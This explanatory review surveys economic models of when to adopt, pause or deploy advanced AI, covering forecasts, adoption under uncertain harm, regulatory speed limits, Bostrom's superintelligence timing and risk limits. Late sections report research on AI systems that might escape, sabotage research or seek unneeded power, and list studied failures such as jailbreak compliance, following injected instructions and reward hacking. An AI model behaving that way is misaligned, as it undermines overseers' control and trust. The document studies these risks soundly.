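Since then, many forecasts have moved to much earlier dates. In October 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In late November, Inc. Russia reported that his co-founder Shane Legg had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

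Others expect a longer wait. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, cites an expert panel with a median of 2050 for AI that beats top professionals at an affordable cost, which is a demanding definition. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, written in March 2026, gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years. The recent record somewhat favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

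Using Cook and Corlouer's table today means counting years from the present. Their 2030 median was eight years away when they wrote, so it now corresponds to 2034. Ord's median of 2038 is about twelve years away, which falls between their first two dates, and the expert panel's median falls between the last two. A forecast of AGI by 2029 is outside the range they tested.

Shorter timelines generally favor faster spending in both models, but Cook and Corlouer found an exception even with a median AGI arrival date of 2030. If success is nearly impossible now but achievable after decades of preparation, and the discount rate is low, the funder may do better to save in case AGI comes late. Ord makes a related point about slow projects. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book or a new research field that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80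 percent of its expected value.

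## Learning about harm before or through use (Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans)

The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model doesn't know when AGI will arrive. Society may also not know whether a new technology is dangerous. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The value of such a pause depends partly on whether people can learn about harm while they wait or only by using the technology.

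### Learning while waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology, such as generative AI, that every sector of the economy can adopt. It improves faster than the old technology but may turn out to have very harmful uses. A planner initially assigns probability p to a disaster coming. If one is coming, it strikes at a rate of λ a year, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each sector using the technology then suffers damage every year, and with probability η that sector cannot switch back to the old technology.

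Each year without a disaster is therefore good news, and the planner's belief falls according to

dp/dt = −λ·p·(1−p).

In their numerical example, p starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year, so the hazard rate p·λ starts at 1 percent a year. After 40 years without a disaster, p is about 3 percent and the hazard rate is below 0.2 percent. Nobody has done any safety research in the meantime, so the hazard rate falls only because the planner has become more confident that the technology is safe.

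The planner switches a sector to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the risk of getting stuck with it. Let Q_O and Q_N be the sector's output with the old and the new technology, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and D the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of Q_N. If the damage is at least as large as the new technology's output, the rule is

Q_N − Q_O > p·λ·η·[Q_O/(ρ−g_O) + (D−1)·Q_N/(ρ−g_N)].

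The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, p·λ·η is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and the sector can't switch back. The term in brackets is the sector's loss in that case, which is the output of the old technology from that point on plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output.

At first the gain is small and p is high, so every sector waits. Waiting a year gives up only that year's gain and keeps open the choice of never adopting. As the new technology's advantage grows and p falls, the sectors with the least potential damage switch first. Adoption then speeds up, because expected damage is proportional to p. When p is already low, halving it roughly doubles the damage the planner will risk, so many more sectors adopt.

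### Why a faster technology can call for slower adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the two technologies start out equally productive, and the old one grows 2 percent a year. The discount rate is 4 percent, half of the sectors that use the new technology can't switch back after a disaster, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The table applies their rule to two growth rates for the new technology.

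| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Sectors adopting, 2.6% growth | Sectors adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

The faster technology starts to spread earlier because it soon produces much more than the old one. But its adoption falls behind that of the slower technology after about 22 years, and it takes almost 60 years to reach every sector, compared with about 40 for the slower one.

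This happens because damage grows along with the technology. If damage is three times output, a sector that can't switch back suffers a net loss worth about 140 years of its current output at 2.6 percent growth, and 1,000 years' worth at 3.8 percent. Faster growth also puts more of a safe technology's benefits further in the future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of them.

The example depends heavily on 3.8 percent being so close to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5 percent, under the same rule, the faster technology reaches every sector in about 32 years and the slower one in about 36. In their *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that faster growth also speeds up adoption if damage stays constant instead of growing with the technology. They think growing damage describes AI better, since a more capable system can do more harm when people misuse it.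 Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

The case for gradual adoption is more robust than this paradox, but it applies poorly to existential catastrophe. Slow adoption protects society in the model because a disaster harms only the sectors that use the technology. An AI system that could end humanity wouldn't need to be used in every sector to do so. In the model, a year without a disaster from today's systems also counts as evidence about the much stronger systems of later decades, which might fail in ways that weaker ones cannot.

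### Why firms adopt too fast

Private firms follow the same rule as the planner, except that they count only the damage they would bear themselves. A social media company, for example, may profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a case in which the damage to the firm is the square root of the damage to society. In that case, all sectors have adopted the technology after about 30 years at the lower growth rate, compared with 43 under the planner, and after about 40 years at the higher rate, compared with 59.

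Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order if the sectors most dangerous to society are the least risky for the companies in them. A government could correct both problems by taxing each sector separately, at a rate equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. A single tax on all users slows adoption but leaves the order unchanged. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily barring only the most dangerous sectors from using the technology can also help. Regulators would need to know roughly where the technology could do the most damage.

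### Learning only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society can recognise many possible misuses of AI without widespread adoption. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that the value of delay depends on this assumption. If people discover harms only by using AI, they learn nothing by delaying, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner.

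This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the two-period model in Gans (2024), a draft of the paper. Using AI brings a benefit of 1 a year. There is a 30 percent chance that it also does damage of 4 a year, and a year of use reveals whether it does. Society doesn't discount the second year.

The first year of use has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But society then knows whether AI is harmful and uses it in the second year only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The total is 0.5. If society waits and learns nothing, using AI in the second year still has an expected value of −0.2, so society declines and ends with 0. If it can learn the truth while waiting, it avoids the first-year loss and gets the full 0.7.

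| How society learns | Can it stop using AI? | Use AI in year one | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | Use |
| Also while waiting | Yes | 0.5 | 0.7 | Wait |
| Only through use | No | −0.4 | 0 | Wait |
| Also while waiting | No | −0.4 | 0.7 | Wait |

If society can stop using the technology, changing only whether it learns about harm before use or through use reverses which order is better. Full use in the first year is a mistake in both cases if society can't stop, because it learns about the harm too late to act on it.

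Tests during a pause will rarely reveal everything. In this example, when society can stop using AI, waiting is better than immediate use only if tests would detect a real harm at least 78 percent of the time. A small trial might do nearly as well as a perfect test. If a trial at a tenth of full scale revealed as much as full use, it would be worth 0.68. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments instead of a pause. Acemoglu and Lensman mention adoption in a few sectors as a topic for future work.

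In the draft's model, however, small trials reveal little. The chance of detecting a real harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so a trial at a tenth of full scale has only a 10 percent chance of finding it. With the benefit and damage from the example, a planner who could never learn would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below 25 percent. Learning through use raises the limit to 40 percent if adoption is reversible. (The draft's printed formula for this limit has a sign error that makes it too high.)

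If adoption is irreversible, the planner in the same model adopts partially over a range of beliefs. At a 20 percent probability of harm, the planner starts with two-thirds of the economy, while a planner who could not learn would adopt everywhere. At 26 percent, the planner starts with nearly half, although without learning there would be no adoption. Above about 29 percent, the planner never adopts. So learning through use can also slow adoption when people are optimistic about AI but couldn't reverse its adoption.

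### Which harms people can find by waiting

Gans doubts that laboratory tests can measure the harms that worry him most. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, the effects of misinformation, disruption to education and job losses are hard to assess without real deployment because they depend on how millions of people change their behaviour. For example, students might lose motivation when AI can write their essays, or they might learn more from personal tutoring, and testing the software alone couldn't show which.

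Drugs and building materials behave about the same in tests as in use, so learning before adoption works better for them. Tests can also show whether an AI model can help with a dangerous task, though not how often people would ask it to. Gans's case for speed applies least to an irreversible loss of control over AI because, as Bostrom noted, we can't learn about existential catastrophes by trial and error.

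The pause letter shows how hard it is to judge such a decision afterwards. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (June 2026) call the letter premature in hindsight. They say that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and that building them had taught people a great deal. This supports Gans's view that scaling up is informative, but it doesn't show that the risk was worth taking, because a bad bet can also turn out well and teach people something.

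### A speed limit that adapts to both kinds of learning

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm chooses in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and scaling it up increases the benefit or harm. Some evidence appears only at larger scale, some only with time, and some, such as a slow side effect of widespread use, only with both.

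The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. It can tax the firm or cap how far it scales the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that one of the best rules is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence. The firm pays no tax below the cap, and the cap can rise faster or slower as the regulator's evidence changes.

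Their first theorem is that no rule gives society a higher expected payoff than the speed limit in the worst case, across everything the firm might know and all the preferences the model allows it. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than direct control by the regulator, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit always achieves at least as much, because the firm can depart from the regulator's plan only by going slower, and it does so only for reasons that also benefit society.

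In the two-period example, suppose a firm receives the whole benefit of AI but suffers only half of the net loss of 3 when AI is harmful. Considering one year alone, the firm would go ahead unless the probability of harm exceeded 40 percent, while society would stop at 25 percent. So if the firm holds back, its private evidence must be bad enough that society would want to hold back too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem, for technologies with a finite number of levels, shows that the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never want to replace later. Other rules can match the guarantee at the start by adding payments that reward firms for moving up to the cap. A regulator would later want to remove those payments, because without them firms would stop earlier when they saw bad evidence. In their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), firms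 learn only by developing the technology, and a fixed tax with an adaptive quota gives the corresponding guarantee.

The guarantee requires several assumptions:

- The firm knows everything that the regulator knows, and possibly more.
- Compared with society, the firm gains more from success or suffers less from harm. A firm that is more cautious than society falls outside the theorem.
- The regulator can observe how far the technology has scaled and can enforce the cap.
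- The regulator knows society's gains and losses in each case and how its own evidence will arrive, since it needs both to calculate the cap.

The model has only one firm, so slowing down never lets a rival take the lead. The guarantee concerns expected payoffs and places no fixed limit on the hazard rate. If the regulator's evidence makes a dangerous technology look safe, the cap may rise quickly.

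### Finding harm and reducing it

Learning whether AI is harmful changes the probability that society assigns to harm, while safety research changes the actual probability or size of the harm. In the two-period example, tests can change the 30 percent probability that society assigns to AI being harmful, but not the damage of 4 if it is. Research that halved the damage to 2 would make the first year of use worth 0.4 on average. Starting at once would then be better than waiting, even if society could learn everything by waiting.

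Delay can also be worthwhile when it reveals nothing about harm, if safety research makes AI less harmful in the meantime. If that research can't continue while AI is in use, waiting a year is better than immediate use as long as the research cuts the damage from 4 to below about 1.7. Someone who supports a pause should therefore say whether it is for testing or for making AI safer, since the case for testing depends on how much the tests reveal, and the case for safety work depends on how productive the research is. Gans draws a similar contrast between models in which society learns about harms and his own, in which the productivity of safety research is unknown.

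The two activities can also replace each other. In the draft, Gans considers investments that limit damage after it appears, such as better cybersecurity or help for people who lose their jobs. These investments make early use less harmful, but they also make the information from it less valuable. In the example with reversible use, the knowledge gained from a year of use is worth 0.7 when the damage is 4 and 0.3 when it is 2. Society then has less reason to start using AI early to learn about it.

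Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend their model to safety research and new institutions. In this version, a bad technology can become good over time, which gives the regulator a second reason to go slowly, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best rule. But the rate of improvement doesn't depend on research spending, so the model can't be used to work out how large the safety effort should be. They also assume that harm never becomes easier to fix as the technology scales up, though safety researchers may need more advanced systems to make progress.

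## Safety research that needs advanced systems to study (Bostrom)

If safety research needs an advanced system to study, developers might build that system first, keep it out of general use, and work on it until it is safe enough to release. How long they should hold it back depends on how quickly the research lowers the risk and on what people lose while they wait.

### Binder's condition

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) lists Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) among earlier work on this question. In Binder's model, humanity faces a background hazard rate δ from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens, and can at any time deploy a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. With probability p the system is misaligned and everyone dies. Otherwise it protects humanity from all the other dangers. Safety research lowers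 p over time, and the only decision is when to deploy.

If M(t) is the probability that humanity is still there at time t, the probability of a good outcome is

W(t) = M(t) · (1 − p(t)).

M falls at the rate δ, so waiting raises W as long as the chance of successful deployment grows faster than that, in proportional terms. The best moment comes when the two rates are equal:

−p′(t)/(1 − p(t)) = δ.

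If research cuts p at a constant proportional rate r, then −p′ = r·p, and the condition becomes

p* = δ/(δ + r).

If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the deployment risk falls 10 percent a year, humanity should deploy once the deployment risk is down to about 1 percent. The condition identifies the best moment only if research doesn't speed up later. If it does, W can start rising again, and waiting through the slow period may be better than deploying during it.

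A country or company that cares mainly about its own survival faces a higher background hazard than humanity does. If it puts that hazard at 1 percent a year, it will deploy a system once the risk falls to 9 percent. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could do harm by making a system just safe enough for a selfish actor while it is still far too dangerous for everyone else. But with steady progress, that actor would soon have reached its 9 percent threshold and deployed anyway. The technique does harm only if someone more careful would otherwise have deployed first.

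### Counting years of life

Bostrom replaces the risk of extinction with ordinary death. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing. His planner maximises the expected remaining years of life of people alive now and gives no weight to anyone born later, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years without superintelligence. With it, people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching is better as long as

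(1 − p) · 1400 > 40,

or p < 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

The timing model adds safety progress. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ = 1/1400 the rate afterwards, and p₀ the risk of launching today. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), and the expected years of life from launching at time t are

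E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) · (1/m₁).

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Apart from the small correction m₁, this is Binder's formula with the death rate in place of the extinction rate. The death rate is 2.5 percent a year, 25 times the 0.1 percent used above, and this difference explains most of the results below. At 10 percent progress a year, Bostrom's planner launches when the risk falls to 19 percent, and Binder's waits until it is just under 1 percent.

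The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delays below. The second column follows from the formula.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
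| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For the 31.4-year entry the forum version prints 14.3 years, the same as the entry beside it, but the formula gives 31.4.)

The planner delays for a long time only when the risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, the work is soon done. If it is very slow, most people now alive would die before waiting made much difference, so the planner launches despite a risk that almost anyone would call reckless.

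### Discounting, quality of life and caution

With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe in a now-or-never launch from 97 to 44 percent.

Bostrom then assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, which makes the planner less patient. He also assumes that each extra year of life adds a little less value than the one before, which reflects the fact that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He takes the strength of this effect from health economics studies. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

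| Assumption added | Risk now 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk now 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk now 80%, falling 10% a year | Risk now 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 75.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 27.1 years |
| Later years of life worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 31.7 years |

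With 10 percent safety progress, the delays change by a few years at most. With 1 percent, they range from 14 to 76 years, so the model gives little guidance to someone who thinks AI is very dangerous and safety research is slow.

Even if life after launch were infinitely good, some risks would be too high to justify launching. As the value of that life grows, the acceptable risk approaches (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), where ρ is the discount rate. This is Binder's formula, with death and impatience both counted as reasons not to wait. At 10 percent progress and a 3 percent discount rate, the limit is 34 percent. Above that limit, the planner waits, because waiting raises the chance of getting that life at all.

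The best time to launch also depends on how long a person has left to live. In the basic model with 10 percent progress, someone with ten years left would launch at a risk of 48 percent, and someone with sixty years left at 13 percent. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off, who include many of the old and sick, would shorten the best delay further.

### A fast approach and a short pause

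In the model so far, the risk falls at the same rate whatever systems exist. In the multiphase version, Bostrom divides the time before launch at the point where AGI becomes technically possible. In phase 1, before that point, researchers have only weaker systems and theory to work with. In phase 2, they can study the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He expects this to bring a burst of progress, a "safety windfall", which fades as researchers solve the easier problems.

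In Bostrom's scenarios, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years of phase 2, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the following five years, and 2 percent after that. He assumes these rates without measurements to support them. Risk falls by 48 percent over the first 1.3 years, a reduction that would take nearly 13 years of research at 5 percent a year.

The next table shows one of his scenarios, in which AGI is five years away, risk falls 5 percent a year until then, and a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk.

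| Period | Length | Risk of launching, start to end | People who die meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5 years | 50% to 39% | 12% |
| First part of the pause | 0.3 years | 39% to 27% | 0.7% |
| Second part | 1 year | 27% to 20% | 2.5% |
| Third part | 5 years | 20% to 16% | 12% |

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the first few months of the pause lower everyone's risk by 12 percentage points, while fewer than 1 percent of people die. Five more years at the end would lower the risk by less than 5 points, while 12 percent of people would die. The planner therefore launches after 1.3 years, when progress slows. Other starting points give similar pauses.

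| Years until AGI (5% progress a year) | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 4 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1 month | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | none | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

Bostrom also lets the planner shorten phase 1. In the five-year scenario with a 50 percent starting risk, the planner would skip phase 1, reach AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years. This raises the risk at launch from 20 to 26 percent, but the launch comes five years sooner. At a starting risk of 80 percent, the planner uses all five years and then pauses for 2.2 years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the planner should reach AGI quickly and then pause before launch.

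This argument supports pausing late more strongly than it supports leaving safety research until late. Research in the model costs nothing and continues throughout, so the planner never has to choose between a researcher now and a researcher later. The windfall in the model is also equally large however little work came before it. If researchers need years of training and tested methods to use the final months well, skipping phase 1 would also shrink the windfall. Gan's model shows exactly how steeply productivity has to rise before waiting is worthwhile.

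In another version, the planner doesn't know the risk and learns about it from tests during the pause. A system with a 20 percent risk fails a test 20 percent of the time, so one test can expose a very dangerous system but can't tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best plan is then a rule that sets the launch date based on the test results. In a scenario with AGI five years away and 10 percent progress before it, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In some other scenarios it shortens the pause, because passed tests reassure the planner.

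### Leaving out future generations

Commenters on the forum version mostly criticized the planner's objective. One argued that a planner who is indifferent to human extinction, as long as people now alive do well, has "obvious giant holes" in its ethics and is a poor guide to policy. Existing people care about their children's future and humanity's, which the count of life-years leaves out.

In replies to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, so it was worth working out separately. He also argued that real governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Another commenter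 sided with Bostrom, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people, asked directly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

Even a small concern for future people makes the best wait much longer. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the basic model, with a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year, the planner would then wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 6 percent. Near the launch date that is best for people themselves, waiting longer reduces their life expectancy only slightly, while the risk continues to fall. A planner who follows Binder's rule and cares only about humanity's survival would wait about 38 years if the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year.

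Bostrom had planned a similar analysis of how to minimise existential risk, but set it aside for possible future work. Until someone does that analysis in the same detail, the short delays he recommends are best read as advice for people who put their own generation first.

### When the pause doesn't hold

Bostrom says that nobody can start a pause at exactly the right moment and end it on schedule, as the planner can, and he lists many ways for a real pause to go wrong. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Development may move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. A temporary ban may become permanent. Unused computing power may build up and make later progress more abrupt.

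Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that such leads now last only a few months. A lead that short would cover the first part of the pause in the example and leave the risk at 27 percent.

Failure matters more if developers have already followed the other half of the advice and hurried to AGI. The table shows the risk at launch in the same scenario.

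| | Pause of 1.3 years | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| AGI after five years | 20% | 39% |
| AGI at once | 26% | 50% |

Bostrom's planner should hurry only if the pause is likely to happen. With his values for the discount rate, quality of life and degree of caution, the formulas imply that the chance of a full pause must be above about 78 percent. This assumes that the alternative is no pause at all and that the chance is the same whether the planner hurries or goes slowly. Someone less confident of a pause should prefer the slower approach, even on a person-affecting view. Bostrom warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

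### Danger before deployment

In the model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, but Bostrom also considers a world that becomes more dangerous as AGI approaches, because of new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones or a war over the technology. If the death rate doubles during the pause, the best pause in the five-year scenario with an 80 percent starting risk falls from 2.2 to 1.3 years. If medicine instead cuts the death rate to its post-launch level, the best pause with a 50 percent starting risk rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years. One commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is without superintelligence, although it would undermine much of the case for hurrying.

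The unreleased system may itself be dangerous. Researchers have to run it to study it, and it might escape, sabotage their work or be stolen. If only survival counts, as in Binder's model, the second part of the pause in the example is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a catastrophe during that year is below about 8 percent. In the following year, when research is slower, the limit is just over 1 percent. A long pause therefore requires very good containment. Bostrom also grants that developers may deploy AI in many small steps rather than in a single launch, in which case much of the risk could arrive while people still think they are pausing.

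### Evidence that AI speeds up safety research

The windfall could come from researchers learning more from the real system than from weaker ones, or from the system doing some of the research itself. Recent evidence mainly concerns the second source. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can find training methods that make other models behave better.

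The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and five worked in parallel on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small, freely available model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. Then they shared their results and tried again. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

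The ten target failures were:

- sycophancy, or giving up the truth to agree with a user
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak"
- following instructions hidden in the material a model processes
- seeking power it doesn't need
- stating things it has reason to know are false
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
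- hiding uncertainty

On all ten, the leading method improved the model's score on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly all cases, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, working up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. The results do show that agents can search through methods cheaply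 when their attempts are scored.

In a smaller study, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

The scores are proxies for how a model behaves in use and don't measure a reduction in existential risk. Nobody knows how a better score on sycophancy or privacy changes the chance that a much more capable system escapes human control. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They also chose failures that people already know how to measure, while a catastrophe might come from a failure that nobody has seen.

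The study also supports the windfall only indirectly. The main experiment used one research model, so it can't show how much faster safety research becomes as models improve, or whether capability research speeds up just as much. And the methods worked on larger models than the ones the agents had studied, which suggests that some safety research doesn't need the most advanced system. That result favours starting early, at least within that range of sizes.

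Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when AI agents work for days at a time. Each experiment would then take much longer, and they warn that safety could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Safety research would then gain less from the first months of a pause, when Bostrom expects rapid progress.

Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating alignment research could make developers confident in an unsafe system, even if the AI systems doing the research are honest and productive. Much of this research is hard for people to check, so the results could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. If the apparent progress during the pause in Bostrom's scenario came from such errors, the planner would launch believing the risk was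 20 percent when it was still 39 percent.

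## Safety research under a risk limit and a deadline (Gan)

Bostrom's planner can wait as long as waiting is beneficial. A government that regulates AI companies has less freedom if it has promised both to keep the danger below a stated level and to keep its own companies ahead of a foreign rival. In a working paper dated November 2026, Gan works out when a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is, and when that research should take place. Gan used Anthropic's AI model Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for the content.

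### Proposals to slow the frontier

In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing" AI, which means controlling when systems above a given capability arrive. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make this possible. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down until safety research catches up, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four possible rules:

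- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, with all computing power serving outside customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research
- a lag, so that companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research
- a limit on the existential risk that each company may cause, such as 1 percent a month, as judged by independent assessors

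The AI Futures Project thinks the risk limit would be the best of these if assessors could apply it well. Companies could advance whenever they had a strong case that doing so was safe, and they would gain by using safer designs. But they would press the assessors to find their systems harmless. IFP, a think tank, suggests a conditional rule instead. Governments would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research, and companies that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources into deployment or safety.

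The AI Futures Project illustrates the risk limit with hypothetical numbers. It supposes that AI, at full speed, takes 18 months to get from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time. The risk limit lowers that chance to about 40 percent, or roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. The group calls even 1 percent "enormously high". That monthly figure assumes the period lasts 18 months; if the limit stretched it to 30, the same total risk would allow only about 0.6 percent a month for each company.

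The deadline reflects the risk that China catches up while American companies delay. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China relies on copying them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly puts China six or seven months behind, and 13 or 14 if it couldn't follow closely after American companies. Gan therefore allows 12 months of delay. The deadline applies to every level of capability, since a rival could overtake at any of them.

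### Computing power, capability and knowledge

Gan models one company whose computing power K doubles every six months. A share x of it goes to capability research, a share s to safety research, and the rest to customers. Capability F runs from 0, when AI automates software engineering, to 1, when it beats top experts. With time in months, it grows by

dF/dt = φ(F) · (x·K)^½.

Four times the computing power therefore makes research twice as fast. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold between the two milestones, because better models speed up AI research. Safety knowledge S grows by

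dS/dt = a · 0.0861 · y(s), with y(s) = ½ + ½·√(s/0.05).

Here a is safety productivity relative to the value that Gan fits to the scenario, and 5 percent is the usual safety share, at which y equals 1. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, for example because the company learns from models already in use. The other half does need it, with diminishing returns. If the company puts everything into safety research, 20 times the usual share, it learns only 2.74 times as fast.

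The hazard rate combines state risk and transition risk:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

The first term, h, is the monthly hazard of running a model of capability F, and k is the hazard of each unit of capability gained. If S stays the same, slower progress adds only state risk, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's accounting.

A company at full speed uses half of its computing power for capability research and 45 percent for customers. Its capability reaches the halfway point after 15 months and the end only 3 months later, and Gan assumes that three-quarters of the hazard falls in those last 3 months. The hazard rate rises from 0.005 to 1.2 a month. Gan's limit is 0.0492 a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and a company at full speed exceeds that limit after 13 months.

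The figure of 0.0861 means that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan derives it by assuming that the fall in probability from 75 to 40 percent comes from a 12-month pause at the start, during which ordinary safety research continues and computing power does not grow. Twelve months of research then add 1.03 to knowledge, which cuts cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40 percent.

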